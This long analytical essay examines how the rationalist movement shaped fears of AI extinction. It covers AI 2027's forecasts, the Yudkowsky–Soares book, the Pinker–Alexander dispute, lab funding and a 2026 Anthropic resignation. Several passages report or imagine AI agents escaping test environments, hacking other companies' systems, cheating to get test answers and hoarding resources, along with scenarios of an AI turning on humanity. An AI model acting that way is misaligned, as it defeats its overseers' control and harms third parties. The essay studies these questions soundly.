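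Brennan is convinced that the violence came from the group's version of decision theory, which required members always to escalate when someone threatened them. But no court has yet decided what any of the defendants did, and Brennan admits that the group's inner life is hard to understand because it has no former members to interview. Snyder's case is hard to explain by a leader's personal hold, since he seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. After his arrest, he dictated to reporters a statement addressed to Yudkowsky, saying he was no longer Yudkowsky's follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it because he thought criminals shouldn't gain an audience by their crimes.

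Io Dodds, a journalist on the edge of the movement, told New Humanist that most people have a "little alarm" that goes off when an apparently logical argument ends in something monstrous. The magazine suggests that some Zizians had learned to silence theirs. Ian Leslie, an outsider who writes about the group, notes that most rationalists are appalled by it. The Zizians were a dozen people who had already fallen out with the community, so they are poor evidence about the thousands who stayed or left peacefully.

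### Disagreeing with the founder, and leaving

Brennan writes that Yudkowsky shows little interest in running a cult. He has kept his distance from efforts to build the community, including its first group house and the organisation that now runs LessWrong. Brennan adds that he surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, discourages social isolation and rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction.

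Yudkowsky's critics have also done well on his own site. Karnofsky's 2012 attack on the institute became one of the highest-rated posts on LessWrong. Taylor's "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019) argued that people have an incentive to believe powerful AI is near because that belief makes their projects look important. Hanson, who disagreed with Yudkowsky in public for years, is still one of the movement's most respected writers. This suggests that Yudkowsky's authority did not depend on his followers never doubting him.

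Most readers can leave just by no longer reading, and the high turnover in the surveys suggests that many did. Leaving is harder for people whose job, home and partner all come from the community. Some Leverage researchers relied on the organisation to provide meals and therapy and even to handle their post, and they felt helpless after they left. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows people from many such groups, told Brennan that members of the same group can have very different experiences. She thinks much depends on whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave.

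In Weber's account, when a charismatic leader goes, the followers may drift apart, or they may turn his authority into rules and offices that other people can fill. Something similar happened to LessWrong when Yudkowsky and other leading writers stopped posting there. Its decline shows that the site had depended heavily on a few people. But by then many of its readers were reading Alexander, and a new team was running LessWrong when it recovered.

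## How have the recent doom stories fared against events?

In 2025 members of the movement published two works that tell the case for AI doom as a story. *AI 2027*, published in April, is a scenario that begins in 2025 and moves forward a few months at a time. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, followed in September. A long scenario is less likely to come true than any one of its events, but readers can check it against what happens. By December 2026 they can check much of the first work and a little of the second.

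### A scenario with dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content of *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Alexander volunteered to make it readable. Kokotajlo had written a rougher scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He got many things wrong but foresaw American limits on chip exports and AI systems that reason step by step.

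The team wrote the new scenario a few months at a time until it reached an ending, then threw it all away and did it again. They ran about 25 exercises in which people acted out how events might go, and took comments from over 100 people. Up to the end of 2026, the forecast mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, the AIs in the story start to speed up AI research, and the team warns that its guesses become much less certain.

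AI 2027 follows an invented company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In early 2026 OpenBrain's AI helps it improve its algorithms 50% faster, and by January 2027 a newer model triples the pace. Over that year the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at every task. AI 2027 treats it as plausible that this last stretch could go up to five times faster or slower.

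In the autumn of 2027, the people overseeing OpenBrain learn that its best AI may be working against them, and the scenario splits in two. In the "race" ending, they press on. The AI behaves well for years, cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 because people are in its way. The team wrote this ending first, then added a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same start. The team says it was trying to predict, not recommend.

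No trend line extends to the part of the story about biological weapons. That part depends on the argument the blogs had been making since 2008, plus Bostrom's treacherous turn. A reader who has just read pages of figures for chips and electricity may not notice where the measurements stop.

The scenario reached readers well outside the movement. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* (2026), a page that grades the forecast, reports that the scenario drew nearly a million visits. According to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), Vice President J. D. Vance has said he read it. The article suggests that the scenario's data, appendices and rambling footnotes made it harder to dismiss than an open letter.

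### The model beneath the story

The team's original method extended the trend in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, until it reached what they call an automated coder. This is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that the method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will take less time than the last. Suppose an AI can do a 40-hour task today and needs to manage a 2,000-hour one, about a working year. If every doubling takes four months, it gets there in about 23 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it gets there in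 about 18 months, and its horizon grows without limit within 40. The measurements so far can't easily distinguish these two curves. Because of these weaknesses, the team looked for other methods. By August 2026 they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and they also had a method based on the companies' revenue.

The graph that the team first shared also contained an error. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual growth of the time horizon with two curves. The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the team's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the faulty graph. Whether the forecast looks accurate or much too fast therefore depends on which curve is used.

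Ramez Naam, a technology writer, criticizes the measurements themselves. METR has to use tasks that someone can mark as done or not done, and real work is messier. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's chart predicted. He thinks the gap is widening. He also says the forecasters did their best without such data and were often "stunningly accurate".

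### Scoring the predictions

*AI 2027* made predictions for 2025, which its authors graded early the next year. They estimated that progress on their numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast, and that most of their other predictions were on schedule. They may have graded themselves generously, but an outsider's count in April 2026 gave a similar result. *AI 2027 Tracker* lists 53 predictions, of which 27 were confirmed, ahead or on track and four were behind. The other 22 were still emerging or too early to test.

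Such counts depend on which predictions are included. The authors call one of their correct predictions, about how companies would train models to follow a written set of rules, easy because it was already true when they published. The table leaves out predictions like that and adds some for 2026.

| *AI 2027* predicted | By | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | Mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
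| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI, in October 2025 | Too fast |
| Leading company's revenue at $18 billion a year | End of 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| Leader three to nine months ahead of the others | Late 2025 | Two months at most among US companies | Wrong |
| Leading company's revenue at $55 billion a year | 2026 | Anthropic at about $67 billion | Slightly too slow |
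| AI does three-week tasks 80% of the time | End of 2026 | Public models do 27-hour tasks half the time | Too fast |
| AI able to hack into servers and spread if it escaped | January 2027 | Agents escaped and hacked another company in mid-2026 | Too slow |

The Anthropic figure is four times the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which *AI #190*, one of the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly news posts, gives as $16.8 billion. The authors' forecasts look worst in the time-horizon row, but that row compares a forecast for the leading company's AI with models that the public can use.

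*AI 2027* forecast progress about one and a half times as fast as it happened, but most people's forecasts were less accurate. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had expected far too little, and experts had expected somewhat too little, as had Todd himself. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much. Readers who dismissed *AI 2027* as science fiction in April 2025 would mostly have made worse predictions than those in it.

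But these predictions are all about money, test scores and what AI can do. The scenario's claim that a superintelligence would turn on humanity hasn't been tested yet, and correct revenue forecasts can't settle it.

### The authors change their minds, twice

Critics focused on the title when AI progress in 2025 fell behind the scenario and the authors pushed their forecasts back. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the site saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians (the dates by which they gave it an even chance) were somewhat later. In 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier, and the table shows Kokotajlo's.

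| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | General AI | Most likely in 2027, median somewhat later |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI researchers that replace human ones | Even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI researchers that replace human ones | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |

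*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress on METR's tasks. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

The November change was larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect AI researchers that replace human ones to arrive in 2027, unless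 companies deliberately slow down. They want the whole industry to pause.

On this measure, the story has done better than the mathematical model its authors built afterwards, and they are still working out why the model failed. It also isn't clear that the METR report deserves so much weight, because it concerns Anthropic, while Naam's less dramatic figures come from OpenAI and Google. The report and Naam's figures may both be right about the companies they describe.

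In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of such AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks the forecasters are partly making up for not updating sooner. This is a fair complaint by the movement's own standards, because people who update properly shouldn't be able to guess the direction of their next revision, and the team's forecasts moved earlier three times in eight months.

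Dwarkesh Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI will probably kill us all within a few years in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the 27 November 2026 episode of his podcast. Kokotajlo corrected him. He expects that people will probably lose control to AIs with the wrong goals in a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially, but that doesn't mean everybody will be dead by then. The other guest, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an explosion in AI ability over the next three years at 10% to 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that even a 10% to 20% chance is high enough to need a serious plan.

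If 2027 passes quietly, many people will say that *AI 2027* has failed. Mowshowitz warned against this in *AI #194*. He thinks the forecasters should lose some credibility, about as much as Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, after giving Trump a real chance when others gave him almost none. But a miss would count more against Kokotajlo than against someone who had said 30%, because he now says that full automation of AI research in 2027 is more likely than not.

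### The book and its invented AI

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025 and immediately became a bestseller. According to Alexander's review, its first part explains why AI is dangerous, its second tells a story about how disaster might happen, and its third covers what to do next. Yudkowsky's institute had already published a free summary of the case, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which follows much the same steps as the blogs and adds that governments can still prevent the disaster.

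The book relies on parables much as "That Alien Message" did. In one, birdlike aliens care deeply about whether a nest contains a prime number of stones, and they find it hard to imagine an intelligent species that doesn't. The parable is meant to show readers, who have never cared how many stones are in a nest, that their own values might look just as arbitrary to an AI. It explains the orthogonality thesis well, but it doesn't show that AIs trained on human writing will end up as different from us as we are from the birds.

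In the second part of the book, the makers of an invented AI called Sable set it to work on a large collection of math problems. It escapes their control and eventually causes a pandemic that comes in several waves. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes made for a video version. The book gives Sable abilities that leading models didn't have but might plausibly gain within a few years, such as reasoning in long strings of numbers that people can't read. The video replaces some of these to make Sable look more like a real system.

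The book has few dates, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that Sable is only an example, so readers can't score it as they can *AI 2027*. Still, parts of the story have become less strange. By October 2026 OpenAI had published a single model's solutions to hundreds of mathematics problems, and AI agents had temporarily escaped their makers' control. Nothing resembling the story's pandemic has happened.

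Most reviewers took the subject seriously and disagreed about whether the book proves its title.

- Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it more accessible than Yudkowsky's earlier writing and "significantly less coherent", with examples that don't quite make sense and premises that nobody fully explains.
- Lawfare's reviewer thought the central thesis remained unproven because it depends on three open questions. How hard is alignment? Would a misaligned AI actually defeat humanity? What will happen before the first superhuman AI exists?
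- Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, pointed out that history is full of failed predictions of catastrophe, including Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He added that a serial doom-monger can still be right.
- Mowshowitz agreed with the argument but not with the certainty. His version of the title is "everyone (probably) dies".

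Soares doesn't treat the title as a certainty either. He told the Brazilian magazine Exame, in *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), that the title is like saying we will die if our bus goes over a cliff. The bus might catch on a tree on the way down, but he said it is sensible to stop it before arguing about the exact odds. But Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

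The comparison with the bus assumes what many of his critics deny. Everybody can see the cliff and knows what a fall does to a bus, but people disagree about whether AI poses a similar danger and how far off it is.

### What do misbehaving AIs show?

In the summer of 2026, groups of AI agents at OpenAI escaped the closed environments where the company was training and testing them. They communicated in ways OpenAI hadn't expected and broke into another company's systems. Nobody had instructed them to do any of this. According to Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI found out only when the other company told it.

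Soares told Exame that such incidents are signs of what the book describes. Companies train AIs on hundreds of millions of hard problems, and the AIs pick up any tendency that helps to solve them, including cheating and hoarding resources. These tendencies become more deeply ingrained than following instructions. He thinks today's AIs are safe only because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), which Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien wrote for the book's first anniversary, discusses the year's incidents as part of the same story.

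The best-known attack on this reading came soon after the book, from Erdil and the other founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on vague theory, parables and the story of Sable instead of evidence. Critics of this kind say that when AIs misbehave, the behaviour looks human, as one would expect of systems trained on human writing. They also say the theory would survive almost any behaviour, because misbehaviour would be taken to show alien drives, and good behaviour would be taken to show that the AIs were too weak to rebel or were biding their time.

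In 2007, Yudkowsky gave readers a way to test the second point. In "Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence", he criticised Earl Warren, who argued during the Second World War that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign that they were planning some. Yudkowsky argued that if sabotage would have been evidence of a plot, its absence had to be at least weak evidence against one.

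The same rule applies to AI. Suppose a reader gives the book's theory a 20% chance, and thinks serious misbehaviour by 2026 was 90% likely if the theory is true and 60% likely if it is false. The incidents should raise her estimate to 27%, whereas good behaviour should have lowered it to 6%. Someone who would have stayed at 20% after years of good behaviour has no grounds for raising the estimate now. Soares's remark about AIs that would fail if they tried comes close to this, since it explains good behaviour without making the theory any less likely.

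The incidents are therefore only weak evidence for the book, because rival theories also predicted cheating. In *AI #178*, Mowshowitz calls the behaviour exactly the kind of misalignment LessWrong had long worried about, but the models he describes "just want to complete tasks" and will break rules to do it. That fits the old story about the wish-granting machine that blows up a building to get your mother out of it better than it fits an alien craving. In the worst case he discusses, the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, as a human student might. Even the anniversary post describes agents behaving much like people, debating, choosing leaders and looking into their own mortality.

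Familiar goals don't make these AIs safe, since people with such goals have done terrible harm with far less ability than a superintelligence would have. If AIs cheat because their training rewards cheating, companies may be able to fix the problem by changing the training. That won't work if any training produces strange goals, as the book argues. The book would have much better evidence than any incident so far provides if an AI worked hard for something no trainer had rewarded and no human would want.

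Most current AIs seem pretty nice most of the time, and Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much we can infer from this about later systems that far outnumber and outthink us. By the rule about Warren, if bad behavior in current AIs is evidence for doom, good behavior must be some evidence against it, though it will be weaker evidence if future training differs greatly from today's.

Other critics doubt that AIs want anything. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that much of the book's argument makes sense only if AIs have real intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether a chess program "wants" to win and answer, "That's between you and your dictionary." The essay treats this as an evasion, because whether AIs truly want things affects what they will do. But a chess program beats its opponents whether or not it wants to, and the agents broke into a company even though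 the question remains unsettled.

Events may persuade people whom the book couldn't. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a longtime LessWrong reader says the book left them "distinctly underwhelmed". They had found Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons for doom convincing, but the risk hadn't felt real until the summer's incidents.

### Alexander and Pinker

The psychologist Steven Pinker expressed doubts about AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026, when a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had put the subject in the news, Alexander challenged him on social media to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined in an open letter, calling such debates a poor way to find the truth.

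According to a summary of the letter on the Chinese news site ITHome, Pinker thought that doom scenarios such as the paperclip maximiser confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and assume that an AI would pursue a single goal at any cost. He was worried about terrorists with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper limits. He argued that careful engineering, independent oversight and human control would help against these, unlike stories about the apocalypse. He also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them.

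Alexander replied with an open letter of his own and proposed a debate. Pinker had objected that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be increased without limit, and had said something similar in 2023 in emails published as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the philosophical difficulties. He mentioned a joke paper from 2017 which argues that no machine can ever be bigger than a human because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

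Alexander then went through Pinker's record. By Alexander's account, in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker had doubted further progress. In 2022 the two argued about whether larger models would stop making silly mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to two. Alexander expected they would, and Pinker didn't. In 2023 Pinker noted that AIs couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially". GPT-4 could already add the trophies, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

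This is damaging, and Pinker had conceded part of it before Alexander wrote. Someone who has misjudged the next step three times should be less sure about the fourth. But it does little to answer Pinker's other argument, that clever machines needn't want to rule, because he could be right about that even if he was wrong about how clever they would get. Alexander's better record is also about predicting machines' abilities.

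Pinker replied on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens with the passage from *AI 2027* in which drones hunt down the last survivors. He observes that Alexander, who has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, thinks this more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. He adds that Alexander hasn't given a date, but that *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year, then about six weeks away.

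Pinker confuses two dates. The authors' note gives 2027 as the most likely year for general AI, but the killing in the scenario comes in mid-2030. He is right that Alexander put his name to a very specific story about the end of the world. But nobody can yet check the part of that story Pinker chose, unlike the part of Pinker's record that Alexander chose.

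## How much of today's fear of AI extinction comes from these blogs?

The resignation that led Alexander to challenge Pinker also led journalists to ask where the fear of AI had come from, and several traced it to the rationalists. They had some reason to, because people in or near the movement helped start three of the companies that now build the most powerful systems. But writers were worrying about the danger long before the blogs, and some of the best-known people who fear it today came to that view through their own research.

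### How the worried came to fund AI companies

Yudkowsky's institute found rich supporters early. According to Timelines, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel became a key donor and public advocate sometime between 2004 and 2009. The New Atlantis reported that Thiel, on a panel with Yudkowsky at the 2009 Singularity Summit, said it was natural to get on board and "save the world" once he had found out about the Singularity. MIRI's *Top Contributors* puts the Thiel Foundation's total donations at $1,627,000 and Alexander's at $45,500.

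Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, became interested in AI risk by reading Yudkowsky's argument about self-improving machines on Overcoming Bias. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that he was sceptical until he and Yudkowsky talked for four hours at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009. He has since given Yudkowsky's institute about $1.6 million.

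In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, was looking for money for DeepMind, the company he co-founded with Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg to build a machine that could do anything a brain can. Legg had argued with Yudkowsky in the comments on Overcoming Bias. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis had once been the second-best chess player in the world under 14, and he spent a year preparing to use chess to get Thiel's attention. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million and became DeepMind's first major backers.

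A LessWrong comment, *Funding I found after some googling*, credits the Singularity Summit with making the pitch possible. Tallinn also invested, but only in later rounds. In *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he corrects a writer who had implied otherwise and puts his fund's eventual stake at about 1%.

Hassabis passed the worry on to Elon Musk. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk told him that he wanted to colonise Mars so that people could escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed them there. Musk hadn't thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. Google then bought the company. At Musk's birthday party in 2015, Larry Page, who ran Google, called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital minds.

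Later that year Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI. Altman had written on his blog in February that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and had recommended Bostrom's book.

Anthropic has the closest ties to the movement. Tallinn met Dario Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, through Yudkowsky's institute. Amodei went on to lead OpenAI's work on language models, but disliked its deal with Microsoft. According to Metz and colleagues' sources, he and others asked OpenAI's board to remove Altman, and left when it didn't. In 2021 about 15 engineers and scientists started Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first big funding round, of $124 million. That was nearly eight times what Open Philanthropy, one of the institute's largest donors, has given the institute in total. Tallinn also wanted someone he trusted on Anthropic's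 board and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, who had once run the institute.

Some of the people most afraid of AI helped to pay for it. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction, since the aim was to reduce the harms and keep the benefits. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up general AI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Tallinn had mixed feelings about Anthropic because even a careful new company meant "proliferation". In 2023, when the AI companies he had funded wouldn't sign a letter calling for a six-month pause, he told Semafor that "Plan A failed."

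Altman's remark probably gives the blogs too much credit. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two students showed that a neural network could recognise everyday objects with surprising accuracy. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu didn't need essays about superintelligence to see the value of this work, and they bid for the team's services until the price reached $44 million.

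Hinton had been developing neural networks for decades. Wright (2026) recalls writing about them for a magazine's Winter 1984 issue, when Yudkowsky was a small child. Without the blogs, the leading companies might have had different founders and talked less about safety, but somebody would very likely have built large networks once it was clear they worked.

### Older warnings, and newer ones

In *Prospect*, the science writer Philip Ball traces the fear of artificial beings to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which workers made in a factory rebel and wipe out humanity. The scientists who warned about thinking machines knew such stories. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing mentioned *Erewhon* and said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

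Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave a more exact warning in 1960. He wrote that if we use a machine we can't easily interrupt, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. He compared such machines to the magic in old tales, which grants exactly what someone asks for. In 2007, Yudkowsky made the same point with a machine that gets your mother out of a burning building by blowing it up.

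I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first machine able to design better machines would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon after.

The rationalists openly credit earlier thinkers for these ideas. Muehlhauser and Salamon's (2012) review cites Turing, Good, John von Neumann, Marvin Minsky and Vinge, and Yudkowsky first met the idea of the Singularity through Vinge. He added a detailed argument that an AI's values would go wrong by default, and found a large audience for it among young programmers. The older terms are now common in business. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity".

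Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award for their work on neural networks, are the best evidence that someone can reach this fear without relying on the blogs. In 2015 Hinton told the New Yorker that he was pessimistic about controlling superintelligence but didn't expect it before 2070. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. By then he thought digital minds might be better than brains at learning, because thousands of copies of one AI can each learn something different and share it immediately. Bengio said that ChatGPT had made him expect human-level AI much sooner. Both men had heard of the movement's arguments, and Hinton gave his 2015 interview for a profile of Bostrom, but they changed their minds because of progress in their own field.

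### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* adds that he left two months before he would have received his shares.

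Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, had publicly agreed with him. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* quotes Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone as ">10% within the next decade". He said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that the estimate was his personal one and that he considered the risk from current models low. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the danger at 70% unless governments or companies step in.

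A Wall Street Journal profile, which also ran in the Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, connected Coxon with the movement. He read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. After studying mathematics at Cambridge, he fell in with London rationalists who wanted to remake the British government, and lived at Newspeak House, where young people interested in technology and politics shared rooms and held events. Its guests included two people who now hold senior jobs at Anthropic. Coxon says he relates to rationalists but opposes some practices associated with them, such as polyamory and veganism.

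In the profile, Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. Researchers at non-profits that had warned of catastrophe for years quickly shared his posts, and some of these groups have funders connected to effective altruism. People who want AI to develop faster called the resignation part of a coordinated plot to win regulations that favour the biggest companies. The profile shows that sympathetic people helped spread his warning, but it doesn't show a plot.

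Coxon's career doesn't fit the theory that the movement's arguments frighten people by themselves. He knew Bostrom's case as a schoolboy, but still spent three years making AI more capable. When a friend tried to persuade him that pretraining was dangerous, he carried on, assuming that governments would slow things down if necessary. Meanwhile, the models improved at mathematics much faster than he had expected, and members of OpenAI's safety team, including Kokotajlo, left. The book helped him interpret these events, but he acted only after they had happened.

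Hubinger's ties are closer, since he was a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute before he joined Anthropic. But two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" in an essay that drew on the company's internal results. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* lists other reasons for alarm that summer. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached the internet from test environments and broken into real computer systems, which could worry people who had never heard of LessWrong.

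### Who else is worried?

In late July, six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The 1,224 signatories warned that AI might soon speed up its own development "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools for slowing development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. A count from soon after publication shows where the signatures came from, with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

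| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Employees of Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the movement, were about five times as likely to sign as Google employees. The movement's influence might explain this, but Anthropic's chief executive also signed, which made it easier for his staff to sign. Worried researchers also choose to work there, as Coxon did when he left OpenAI. Half of these signatures came from the other two companies. The letter doesn't mention extinction, and Mowshowitz considers this a strength because people could sign without sharing any particular view of the risk. The letter is good evidence that many insiders expect rapid change, but much weaker evidence that they expect doom.

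Surveys reach people with fewer connections to the movement. In late 2023 Katja Grace, who had blogged alongside Hanson on Overcoming Bias, led a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Most were ordinary machine-learning researchers. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or something as bad, at about 5%. Between 38% and 51% gave it at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Only about 15% of those invited replied, and worried people may have been more likely to take part.

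The public was worried long before Coxon became known. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 46% of American adults said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Few of them can have got this worry by reading the blogs, since LessWrong's largest survey had about 3,000 respondents. Some had probably used ChatGPT, seen *The Terminator*, or read a newspaper article quoting somebody who had read Yudkowsky. A poll can't separate these influences, and "somewhat concerned" could include both people who felt real dread and people who were just being polite.

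### Does it matter where an idea came from?

After Coxon's resignation, Josh Marshall, who founded the political site Talking Points Memo, wrote that he was stuck on how many AI doomers were rationalists, effective altruists or longtermists. He considers the popular versions of these movements "a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas", and says their prominence gives him a lot of pause. But he adds that this doesn't mean AI is fine. In a later essay for the site, he says the same kinds of people are everywhere, both among the people building AI and among the people warning about it.

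Marshall is right on both points. If a friend says it is raining and you find out that he was reading last year's forecast, his word is no longer a reason to take an umbrella, but you haven't learned that it's dry. Bad origins can cancel the evidence that someone's belief seemed to provide, but they can't make the belief less likely than it was before you heard that they held it, unless people of that kind are wrong more often than chance.

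Some critics think people who predict the end of the world are very often wrong. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* argues that Western societies have feared one technological apocalypse after another since the First World War, including aerial bombing, overpopulation and pollution, and that civilisation is still here. This is a fair use of the outside view, and it should lower anyone's starting estimate of the risk. But nobody could look back on a correct prediction of extinction, so the unbroken record of failed predictions is less reassuring than it looks. The essay also argues that readers should judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

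In Prospect, Ball is dismayed that reporters hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and assumed that the people making the technology must know best. He thinks AI companies have spent years presenting their staff as geniuses, and that talk of extinction makes their products sound more powerful while drawing attention away from present harms such as lost jobs and stolen work. Companies do gain from looking powerful, but this explains their marketing better than it explains why someone would give up his shares to criticise his employer. If the talk distracts from other harms, that is a reason to cover those harms more, but it doesn't show that the talk is false.

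John Horgan, a science journalist, once dismissed the Singularity because of the people who believed in it. In *The Singularity Cult*, he recalls that 17 years earlier he treated it as a joke, "a harmless cult for techies". He now takes it seriously, and one of his two reasons is ChatGPT. The believers hadn't become any less odd, so their oddness had been weak evidence about whether they were right.

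### How many separate warnings are there?

How much a long list of worried experts should sway a reader depends on how many of them reached their opinion separately. Suppose she gives disaster a 5% chance, and thinks an informed person is twice as likely to warn of the danger if it is real as if it isn't. Four independent warnings would raise her estimate to about 46%. If three of the four people were only repeating the first, it would rise to about 10%.

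| Where the four warnings came from | Her new estimate |
|---|---|
| Four people who worked it out separately | 46% |
| Two sources, with two people repeating each | 17% |
| One source, which all four are repeating | 10% |

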